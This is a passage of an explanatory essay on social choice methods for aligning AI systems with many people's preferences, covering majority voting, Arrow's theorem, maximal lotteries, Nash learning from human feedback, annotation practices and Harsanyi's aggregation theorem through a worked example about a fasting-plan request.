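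Members of Group 2 may object to anyone getting a detailed fasting plan, perhaps because they have seen a friend develop an eating disorder. If they mind others getting one as much as getting one themselves, they score zero under personalisation, and the average falls to 5.5, the same as giving A to everyone. In general, if Group 1's plans lower each Group 2 member's score by x points, the average under personalisation is 10 − 0.45x. This stays above B's 6.15 until x reaches about 8.6.

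So the case for personalisation depends on a number that developers seldom collect, because they usually ask annotators which of two answers is better rather than who should be able to get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a related distinction between preferences about one's own welfare and judgments that take everyone into account, and they warn that annotators' answers may reflect neither.

Some choices affect many people and can't be made separately for each. Baum cites an estimate that a self-driving car's energy use per mile can vary by 13 per cent depending on how its makers program it. Letting each owner choose the speed gives owners standing but excludes everyone else who lives with the pollution. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government adopting one system that affects all its citizens, and say that running two would come close to splitting the country. They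 also warn that systems built for different groups may have to interact and could come into conflict.

Even where personalisation works, it needs limits. Halpern and colleagues note that it can narrow what users read and reinforce what they already believe, and that other researchers have therefore called for bounds on it. A bound that applies to every user is still a shared target. It covers fewer questions than a full set of behavioural rules, but people are likely to disagree most about requests near the bound.

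### Whether preferences are the right material

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregating preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is evidence about those things and not a target. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The result fairly measures what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show that the model should generate the stories. The copyright holders may deserve a veto, however many people vote against them. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of demeaning joke, counting their votes will produce a system that tells such jokes.

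They also doubt that everyone has a complete ranking of the options. Someone may find two options too different to compare, and forcing a choice between them records a preference the person doesn't have. Comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences is also difficult.

They propose instead to align each system with standards for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. An assistant should help its user without harming others, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. If people can't agree, each party can often run its own system with little harm to the rest. Where a system would seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also allow developers to rely on norms that people *would* agree to.

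This is a persuasive reason to ask people "should an assistant do this?" instead of "which answer do you like?" if the first question is what the developer wants to know. Changing the question does less to remove the disagreement. Respecting the user's autonomy favours answering the fasting request in full, while avoiding harm favours declining it, and people who accept both norms will still weigh them differently. Relying on norms that people would hypothetically accept also brings back the problem of forecasts that nobody can check.

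### Fair procedures instead of a true theory

Another response starts from the fact that reasonable people will continue to hold different moral beliefs. Even a developer who found the correct moral theory could not convince everyone of it, and building the theory into a widely used system would impose it on those who disagreed. On this view, the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. The best-known method is the "veil of ignorance", developed by the political philosopher John Rawls. People choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, so nobody can favour their own position.

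People can disagree just as reasonably about the procedure. Suppose someone choosing an answer to the fasting request from behind the veil has a 55 per cent chance of belonging to Group 1. Option B has the higher average, 6.15, but more than half the time it gives that person a 3. Option C guarantees a 6. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for weighing everyone's utility equally, which leads to B. Rawls used his to argue for priority to the worst-off, which favours C. Some people would refuse to go behind the veil. Someone who believes that handing out the plan is gravely wrong may see no reason to set that belief aside while deciding whether to allow it.

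A defender can reply that a fair procedure doesn't have to satisfy everyone. People who lose elections usually accept the result, though they may also dislike the voting system. This seems right, but it lowers the goal from principles that everyone endorses to a decision that the losers can accept.

Despite these objections, a developer can't avoid aggregation, since training applies some rule even when nobody has chosen one, so a developer who ignores the problem isn't neutral. The developer could decide not to deploy the system, and Bachmann and colleagues treat whether to deploy as the earliest decision the public should have a say in. If the system goes ahead, the objections are reasons to measure better things and to be open about the procedure.

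### How developers use public input

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec resembles bounded personalisation. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a small set of hard rules binds everyone, while users and developers can override a larger set of defaults. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations.

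OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible responses to each. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time and disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

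An average of 80 per cent could hide a minority whose views the document ignores. If Group 1 made up 70 per cent of the population in the four-option example and a rulebook copied its ranking exactly, Group 1 would agree with the rulebook on all six pairs of answers and Group 2 on only two. Average agreement across pairs would then be 80 per cent. OpenAI's figure may have a less worrying explanation, but we can't tell from the average alone.

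OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, deferred others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone where they disagreed. It says later work might offer several sets of defaults. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Public input therefore has the least influence on the hard rules, which users can't override by personalising. OpenAI has a reason for caution, since participants judged single conversations and had no occasion to consider risks such as large-scale political manipulation, but a consultation could ask them about those risks.

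Anthropic gives its own document more authority and describes a less structured role for the public. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors as its authors, and acknowledges external reviewers. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says publishing it helps people give useful feedback.

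Anthropic had earlier tried a more direct method, in which participants used Polis, an online platform for finding out what large groups think, to propose principles for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. The company reported that the resulting constitution shared only about half its values with the one Anthropic's staff had written for Claude.

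## Majority voting

Once a developer has settled whose preferences count, the most familiar way to combine them is to let the majority decide. With more than two options, this takes a series of head-to-head contests, and the four possible answers to the fasting request produce six:

| Contest | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A (answer in full) against B (decline) | 55–45 | A |
| A against C (information and a referral) | 55–45 | A |
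| A against D (answer evasively) | 55–45 | A |
| C against B | 55–45 | C |
| C against D | 100–0 | C |
| B against D | 100–0 | B |

A beats every other option head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The complete majority ranking is A, C, B, D, the same as Group 1's ranking. Group 2 loses every contest on which the groups disagree, and its members get an answer worth nothing to them. The result would be the same if they valued that answer at minus 1,000, because a vote shows only which option a person prefers.

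When a population consists of two groups whose members all share the same ranking, majority voting always adopts the larger group's whole ranking. This matters less in a parliament, where the losers of one vote may win the next. But a reward function covers thousands of kinds of request, and if the same 45 per cent of people are in the minority on most of them, the other 55 per cent will control most of the disputed behaviour.

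### The case for equal votes

Ignoring the intensity of people's preferences also has advantages. Comparison data rarely include it, and a developer who counts votes doesn't have to assume that a point of utility means the same to two people. Nobody gains influence by claiming to care more, although with three or more options people can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

Kenneth May gave majority rule a more formal defence in 1952. He proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of an option as soon as one more person moves towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as an early "characterization theorem", a result that picks out one rule by the conditions it meets. Anyone who rejects majority rule for a two-way choice must therefore reject one of May's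 conditions or bring in information that votes don't contain, such as how strongly people feel.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that if a majority ranks one answer first, a language model should give that answer.

### Votes as evidence about a fact

Another argument for majority rule applies when people disagree about a question that has a right answer. Suppose 100 annotators check whether a summary contains an error. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and they split 55 to 45. Each vote multiplies the odds for its side by 60/40, or 1.5. Forty-five votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining ten give odds of 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance of being right.

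In 1785, Condorcet proved the first general result of this kind, now known as the jury theorem. *Jury theorems* distinguishes two typical conclusions of such results: larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and very large groups are almost certain to be right. If each person is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 57 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 about 84 per cent, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. If each person is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows.

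The theorem assumes that voters are competent (right more often than not) and independent. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both assumptions at once. Suppose annotators are right 70 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, but only 30 per cent of the time on the fifth, which is misleading. They are competent, because they are right 62 per cent of the time overall, but they aren't independent, because their mistakes cluster on the same questions. A majority vote among thousands of them would get about four questions in five right, and adding more people wouldn't help. Conitzer and colleagues note that people from varied backgrounds are less likely to miss something important, which is a reason to recruit a mixed crowd as well as a large one.

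A 55 to 45 split over values gives no such evidence. The two groups in the four-option example may agree on every fact about ten-day fasts and still disagree about whether an AI system should help with one. A bigger survey would measure the 55 per cent more precisely, but it wouldn't make it more likely that answering in full is correct.

Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers could still treat votes as evidence. They would have to argue that people are usually right about the contested question and reach their views independently. It is hard to believe that people who learned their views from the same families, churches or newspapers reached them independently.

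### Cycles

The four-option example has a clear winner because it contains only two rankings. With three, the head-to-head results can contradict one another. Take a different population of 100 people, who consider only answering in full (A), declining (B) and giving general information with a referral (C):

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
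| 35 | B | A | C |
| 25 | C | B | A |

The 35 people in the middle row want the system to decline, but they think partial information about fasting is more dangerous than a full plan. A beats C by 75 to 25, C beats B by 65 to 35, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever answer the system gives, at least 60 of the 100 people would prefer one particular alternative.

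A developer who doesn't notice the cycle can accidentally settle it by the order in which they compare the answers. Suppose they compare two answers, then compare the winner with the third. If they start with A and B, B wins and then loses to C. If they start with A and C, A wins and then loses to B. The final winner is always the answer left out of the first comparison.

The economist Duncan Black found that cycles cannot occur if we can place the options on a line so that everyone has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the standard example of Condorcet's paradox does not meet this condition. The example above does not meet it either. Its options run A, C, B from most to least permissive, and the 35 people rank C, the middle option, last. If they preferred C to A instead,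 C would beat A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, and the cycle would disappear.

On such a line, the Condorcet winner is the median person's favourite, so majority voting picks a compromise only if that person prefers one. The original four answers also fit on a line, in the order A, C, B, D. Group 1 has 55 people, so the median person belongs to it and wants a full answer.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow showed that no method of combining rankings is free of problems like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out his requirements:

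- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for any consistent rankings people might have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

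Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can meet all five requirements. Majority rule fails only the second, because it can produce cycles. It is not dictatorial even in the four-option example, where Group 1 gets everything it wants, because Group 1 is not a single person and its ranking would lose if six of its members changed sides.

The Borda count always produces a ranking, apart from ties, but it violates independence. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, C wins the four-option example with 200 points, followed by B with 190, A with 165 and D with 45. Removing D, the evasive answer, which everyone ranks below both B and C, makes A the winner with 110 points, ahead of C with 100 and B with 90, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

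This happens because Group 2 ranks D between C and A, so including D widens the gap between C and A on 45 ballots. A developer's target can therefore depend on which bad answers happened to be among the candidates. A defender of the Borda count could reply that D is relevant, because Group 2 hints at how much it dislikes the full answer by ranking it below even an evasive one. They could add that an independent rule has to ignore this hint.

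Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone working with rankings has to relax independence to avoid dictators, ruling cliques and individual vetoes. A similar theorem applies when developers want only a single winner.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that aligning a system with many people is impossible, or that all rules are equally bad. A rule that fails for some conceivable population may work well for the actual one, for example if people's preferences fit on Black's line. The theorem also assumes that rankings are the only input. A developer who has utilities that are comparable across people can average them. Averaging always gives a ranking, and how it ranks two options depends only on how much people value those two. Sen has long promoted what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a "possibilist" reading of the field, which treats impossibility results as a starting point for finding changes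 that make acceptable rules possible.

### Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule ranks options by how many head-to-head contests each one wins. In the four-option example, A scores 3, C scores 2, B scores 1 and D scores 0. A Condorcet winner always comes first, since it wins every contest. In the three-group cycle, each answer wins once, so all three tie and the developer needs another way to choose.

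Developers can use Copeland's rule without meaning to. When several annotators judge the same pair of outputs, many projects keep only the majority's verdict and then fit the reward function. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the implicit rule from the Borda count to Copeland's.

A Bradley-Terry fit with complete data ranks outputs by their Borda scores, which are their average shares of the vote against the other candidates. In the four-option example, these shares are 67 per cent for C, 63 for B, 55 for A and 15 for D. Keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair turns every 55 into 100 and every 45 into 0, so the averages become 100 per cent for A, 67 for C, 33 for B and 0 for D. This step, which looks like data cleaning, changes the target from C, a referral, to A, a full fasting plan.

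This calculation assumes that enough people judge each pair to reproduce the population's majority, but many projects use only three. If we draw panels of three at random from the hundred people, A beats C in only 57 per cent of them, and C keeps the highest average. A overtakes C only once the panels reach about 19 members. Small panels therefore give results between those of the two rules.

Recording only the majority's choice also removes information about how contested it was, so the reward model is trained the same way on a narrow majority as on a unanimous one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 55 to 45 split gives the preferred output a reward score 0.2 higher than the other's. When only the win is recorded, the training loss keeps falling as this gap grows, and the gap stays finite only because developers stop training or penalise large scores.

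### Maximal lotteries

In a cycle, every answer loses to another by a majority. A maximal lottery is a random choice with probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

We can find the probabilities with a game. Two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice. A player's payoff is the number of people who prefer that player's answer minus the number who prefer the opponent's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. When majority preferences form a cycle, the game resembles rock-paper-scissors, where anyone who always makes the same choice will lose to an opponent who expects it. The maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability so that a player who picks answers at random with those probabilities at least breaks even on average, whatever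 the opponent does.

In the three-group cycle, A beats C by a margin of 50, C beats B by 30, and B beats A by 20. The maximal lottery picks A 30 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 20 per cent. If the opponent always names A, a player using this lottery names B half the time and gains 20, which adds 10 to the average. The player names C a fifth of the time and loses 50, which subtracts 10. The average gain is therefore zero, and it is also zero if the opponent always names B or always names C.

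These probabilities don't match shares of support. Only 35 people rank declining first, but it gets half the probability. C alone beats declining, and players seldom risk naming C because A beats C so heavily.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly to get around Arrow's theorem. They cite a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that no other random rule satisfies suitable versions of Arrow's conditions. The proof assumes that each person prefers the lottery that is more likely to give them the better answer, however small or large the improvement.

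The randomness does not help Group 2 in the original example, because the maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner when one exists, so the system always answers in full. Randomness also works badly for some requests. With the probabilities above, a user who wants the full fasting plan can keep asking, and has an 83 per cent chance of getting it at least once in five attempts.

### Nash learning from human feedback

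Nobody can write out the payoffs for every possible reply to every prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a training method that approximates the solution of the game:

1. The developer trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two replies and estimates the share of people who prefer the first reply.
2. The language model writes one reply and an opponent writes another. The preference model's estimate serves as the reward.
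3. The developer adjusts the language model towards replies that do well against the opponent, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Unlike a reward model, which gives each reply a single score, a preference model compares replies in pairs and so can represent a cycle. With unlimited data, its estimate for a pair also doesn't depend on which other replies the developer collected, whereas adding or removing a reply like D can change the order of a reward model's fitted scores.

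P(π beats π′) is the chance that people prefer a reply from model π to one from model π′. The aim is to find the π that maximises the minimum of P(π beats π′) over all opponents π′. This gives a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a model, and neither can gain by changing their choice alone. For a single prompt with a fixed list of replies and no penalty for drift, the optimal π is a maximal lottery.

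The opponent in the main version is a blend of the current model and the starting model. For a simplified setting, Munos and colleagues proved that the current model itself approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. Many older methods converge only when all previous versions of a player are averaged, and keeping that many copies of a large language model would take a lot of storage.

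They also argue that the equilibrium responds more smoothly to small changes in the population than the best reply under a reward model does. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a near-perfect cycle. A tiny change in the size of one type makes the reward-based system switch completely from one reply to another, but barely alters the equilibrium. This smoothness holds inside a cycle, but with only two replies the equilibrium also switches completely when support passes 50 per cent.

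Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the approach on made-up populations with preferences among three colours, using a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. In one population, two-fifths of people ranked red first, green second and blue third, and the rest ranked blue first, red second and green third. Standard RLHF made the model answer "red" almost every time, although a majority put blue first. When the researchers removed green, RLHF made it answer "blue". A self-play method related to Nash learning produced "blue" in both cases. In another test, majority preferences formed a cycle, so each colour beat one of the others and lost to the third. The self-play method then produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

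These experiments confirm that the training does what the theory predicts, but three colours are far simpler than open-ended text. Munos and colleagues tested a more realistic task, summarising online posts, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from their best versions to those from an RLHF baseline in 52 to 60 per cent of comparisons. They warn against treating this as proof that their method is better, because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model. Results from a single judge also don't measure how well a method handles disagreement between people. Nash learning has a stronger theoretical guarantee about average utility than standard RLHF, but that is a different aim from respecting majorities.

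### What majority labels leave out

Whatever rule they plan to use later, developers often apply majority voting when labelling data, by keeping only the most common label when annotators disagree about an item. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the effect of this practice in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts in the training set.

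For 43 per cent of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". They also marked the words that led them to their labels. Pairs who chose different labels for such a post usually marked many of the same words, and some marked exactly the same ones. This suggests that they read the post the same way but set the boundary between the two labels in different places, though with three annotators per post, ordinary mistakes are hard to rule out.

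The researchers then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. They trained one on majority labels, one on the proportions of votes, and one to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately, then averaged the last one's predictions. All three were right on 80 to 83 per cent of undisputed posts but only 55 to 58 per cent of disputed ones. They differed more in confidence. When the majority-label model misclassified a post on the border between "hate speech" and "offensive", it gave its wrong answer an average probability of 71 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the model trained on proportions and 50 per cent for the one that predicted individual annotators.

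Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how they collect labels, because better training methods won't recover the disagreement that majority voting discards. The accuracy results support this only weakly. They appear to treat the majority label as correct, so a model that predicted the dissenting annotator's label would be marked wrong. The confidence results are more persuasive, since training on majority labels alone doesn't teach a model to be less confident where annotators disagree, although averaging 106 predictions also tends to lower confidence. Muhumuza and colleagues studied one dataset and one family of models, and they present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

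Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had more success with training in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained models to predict each group's label. These models did better than models trained on majority labels, but the researchers also used majority labels to score them. The result therefore shows that information about dissent helps a model predict the majority, but not that the model's answers preserve the dissenters' views.

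Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to recover raters' views from their ratings. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. For each person, they derived simple rules that mark a conversation as unsafe when certain features occur together. They did the same for the majority rating within each demographic group and across all raters.

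Some disagreements arose because raters misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation as unsafe for what the user wrote, although they were told to judge the chatbot's reply. Outvoting these raters seems right. Other disagreements were about what counts as a safe reply. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and changed the subject. Millennial raters judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most demographic groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A system trained on the majority label would not learn those rules.

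Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules that the majority's policy lacks, so that the combined policy covers harms that any group has flagged. This would protect minorities who want more caution, but not those who think the majority is too strict. The method can't represent that view because it assumes that a conversation is safe until some feature makes it unsafe. In the four-option example, the combined policy would give Group 2 something close to a veto over the fasting plan. The rules depend on features that language models helped to choose, and the evidence about human groups comes from one dataset. Using each group's majority rating also hides disagreement within the group.

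Some of the loss comes from asking people to pick one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept as many replies as they liked, with three people judging three replies to each of 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two replies had majority support, so choosing one winner would discard another that most of the judges accepted. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence, for which 1957 (when Malaya became independent) and 1963 (when Malaysia was formed) are both defensible answers.

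The 79 per cent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the figure is not evidence that those answers reflect different cultural outlooks.

Asking people which answers they find acceptable can still change the target. Suppose the people in the four-option example accept any answer worth at least 5 to them. Then 55 accept the full plan, 45 accept a refusal, 45 accept an evasive answer, and all 100 accept general information with a referral. The referral wins, although it loses to the full plan when people choose between the two.

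## Averaging utilities

Unlike majority rule, the mean rule takes account of how strongly people feel, because it chooses the answer with the highest average utility. In the four-option example, each group adds its utility, multiplied by its share of the population, to an answer's average:

| Answer | From Group 1 (55 people) | From Group 2 (45 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Answer in full | 5.50 | 0.00 | 5.50 |
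| B. Decline | 1.65 | 4.50 | 6.15 |
| C. General information and a referral | 3.30 | 2.70 | 6.00 |
| D. Answer evasively | 1.10 | 2.25 | 3.35 |

Declining wins, although 55 of the 100 people would rather have the full plan or the referral. Moving from A to B takes seven points from each member of Group 1 (385 in total) and gives ten to each member of Group 2 (450 in total). The minority gets its way because its members have more at stake and are nearly as numerous as Group 1. If Group 2 had only 40 of the 100 people, its gain of 400 points would be smaller than Group 1's loss of 420.

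The same feature gives a lot of power to anyone with a very large utility. Suppose one member of Group 1 values the full plan at 100 instead of 10. A's total rises from 550 to 640, above B's 615, so one person has changed the result for everyone. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for someone who gets far more utility than others from the same thing. In real data, the 100 could also be an exaggeration or a typing error.

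### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi published an argument for adding utilities that doesn't assume at the start that we should add them. It concerns choices between gambles, and has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory. This means that we can give every outcome a number, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, weighted by probability.
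2. Society's ranking follows expected utility theory too. In our case, "society" is the AI system's target.
3. If everyone considers one gamble at least as good as another, society does as well, and if someone also considers it better, society ranks it higher. This is a Pareto condition.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

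Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for option x, and wᵢ is a positive weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each person's utility is set at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut, and society's utility is set at 0 if both get coconuts. The example compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

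Suppose one coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads and gives them nothing on tails, while another gives only Ann her apple on heads and only Bob his strawberry on tails. Each person has an even chance of their fruit in both tosses, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition society must be too. Since society ranks gambles by their average utility, and if giving out no fruit has zero utility, its utility for giving both people their fruit must equal its utility for giving only Ann hers plus its utility for giving only Bob his.

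The rest of the proof connects these amounts to Ann's and Bob's own utilities. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 70 per cent chance of a banana, and nobody else is affected, society must be indifferent too. The value society assigns to giving her an apple is therefore 0.7 times the value it assigns to giving her a banana, and the banana's value is her weight.

### Equality and the theorem's premises

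The theorem is awkward for anyone who wants a system to value equality for its own sake. Suppose the referral (C) were worth only 4.5 to everyone. A society that judges each answer by how its worse-off group fares would rank C above declining, which leaves that group with 3, and the full plan, which leaves it with 0. If this society follows expected utility theory, it must also rank C above a coin toss between declining and the full plan. But the toss is worth 6.5 on average to Group 1 and 5 to Group 2, so everyone would prefer it to C.

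The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. It argues that an AI built on anything other than a weighted sum of utilities could make a choice that is bad for every member of the population. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI alignment.

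An egalitarian can reply that the coin toss appeals to everyone only because they don't know how it will land. We already know that one group will end up with 3 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. Others deny that society should follow expected utility theory. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it, but still think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because the value of the toss is an average of the two outcomes and can't exceed both.

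These objections have some force, but anyone who rejects the Pareto condition for gambles must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, and an AI system that makes millions of uncertain choices may do so often. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that even a ranking that slightly violates the condition stays close to a weighted sum.

The theorem requires a fixed population. The forum post acknowledges that if the population could change, people, and perhaps the AI, would have a reason to create or modify people whose preferences suit them. The theorem also requires people to agree about the probabilities, because when they disagree, fixed weights can conflict with Pareto efficiency, as Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters*.

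### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's conclusion doesn't determine the weights. Suppose we count one point of Group 2's utility as w points of Group 1's. The winner in the four-option example then depends on w:

| Weight on Group 2 | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 0.815 | A. Answer in full |
| 0.815 to 0.917 | C. General information and a referral |
| Above 0.917 | B. Decline |

Under the theorem, a developer must add utilities but could still give any of the three answers. The theorem excludes only the evasive answer, which the Pareto condition already rules out by itself because everyone prefers B and C to it.

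Equal weights mean nothing until we fix the size of a unit of utility for each person. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this objection to the standard practice in economics of averaging utilities across a population and citing Harsanyi in support. The problem also affects the usual answer to utility monsters, given in a reply under the forum post, which is to multiply such a person's utilities by a small number. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how small that number should be.

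The sum also may not measure anyone's welfare. The utilities come from choices between gambles, which depend on people's attitudes to risk as well as on how good they think the outcomes are. Group 1 gives the referral a 6, halfway between the evasive answer at 2 and the full plan at 10, so its members are indifferent between the referral and a coin toss for the other two. They may think the referral is halfway between the other two in value, or they may think it is much worse than that but dislike risk.

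For this reason, Sen described Harsanyi's result as a "representation theorem" with little ethical importance, because it shows that we can write society's ranking as a sum, but not that the sum adds up how well people's lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with a separate utilitarian ranking that adds up people's utilities for outcomes without risk, then prove that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. This is a good answer to Sen if the first sum is meaningful, but that already requires a way to compare different people's utilities.

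### Putting people on a common scale

To use the mean rule, we have to assume that a one-point gain is the same size for everybody, but we don't have to know who is better off overall. If we add 20 points to all of Group 2's utilities, every average rises by 9 and the winner stays the same. Other rules require different comparisons, such as comparing utility levels to find the worst-off person. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers, with working out which rules each kind of comparison allows.

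Developers can put people on a common scale by normalising their utilities, which means rescaling each person's numbers by a fixed procedure. The choice of procedure can decide the result:

| Scale | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 5.50 | 6.15 | 6.00 | 3.35 | B |
| Each person's worst is 0 and best is 1 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.225 | A |
| Each person's utilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.176 | 0.202 | 0.227 | −0.606 | C |

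Averaging the original points makes sense if they have a shared meaning, for instance because the survey described what a 3 and an 8 stand for. This keeps all the information about who cares more. But people use rating scales differently, and someone who never rates anything above 7 will have less influence than someone who uses the full range.

The second method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities so that the distance between best and worst is the same for everyone. This resembles giving everyone one vote, and it removes utility monsters because a maximum of 100 is rescaled to 1, like everyone else's. However, someone with a slight preference then counts as much as someone for whom the question is a matter of conscience. In the four-option example, Group 1's utilities span 8 points and Group 2's span 10, so rescaling both to the same range increases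 Group 1's influence enough to make A win.

The result of this method can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose a fifth answer mocks the user and is worth −1 to Group 1 and 0 to Group 2. Group 1's range grows to 11 points, so the gaps between its other answers shrink after rescaling. The averages become 0.65 for declining, 0.62 for the referral and 0.55 for the full plan, and the winner changes from A to B. Averaging utilities on a fixed scale satisfies Arrow's independence condition, but rescaling to fit the available options violates it. A developer can avoid this by fixing the best and worst outcomes in advance for all requests, though people may then disagree about which outcomes to use.

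The third method equalises how much each person's utilities vary. It uses all the options instead of only the two extremes, so it distinguishes someone who hates one answer and likes the rest equally from someone with evenly spaced preferences. Its result also depends on which options are listed.

### Looking for an outside unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to find something outside people's heads to serve as a unit. They define it as a change that everyone welcomes and that adds the same amount to a person's utility wherever that person starts. If t is the number of units added to situation x, the requirement is:

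u(x plus t units) = u(x) + t

Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who measures everyone's utility in a common unit, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions, must add the utilities. Money would serve as the common unit if an extra dollar were always worth the same to a given person, however much that person already had.

Several units often qualify, and the choice between them can change which option wins. In the four-option example, everyone prefers the referral (C) to the evasive answer (D), so the unit could be a shift in probability from D to C. Moving all the probability from D to C is worth 4 points to Group 1 and 1 point to Group 2. Treating these as equal makes each of Group 2's points count four times as much as each of Group 1's, and B wins easily. But everyone also prefers declining (B) to the evasive answer. Moving all the probability from D to B is worth 1 point to Group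 1 and 5 to Group 2, so using this shift as the unit makes each of Group 2's points count a fifth as much as each of Group 1's, and A wins.

Caradonna and Raines show that, for gambles over money, several well-known rules differ only in their unit. These include Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. The difference in units explains why the rules disagree, but Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral reasons.

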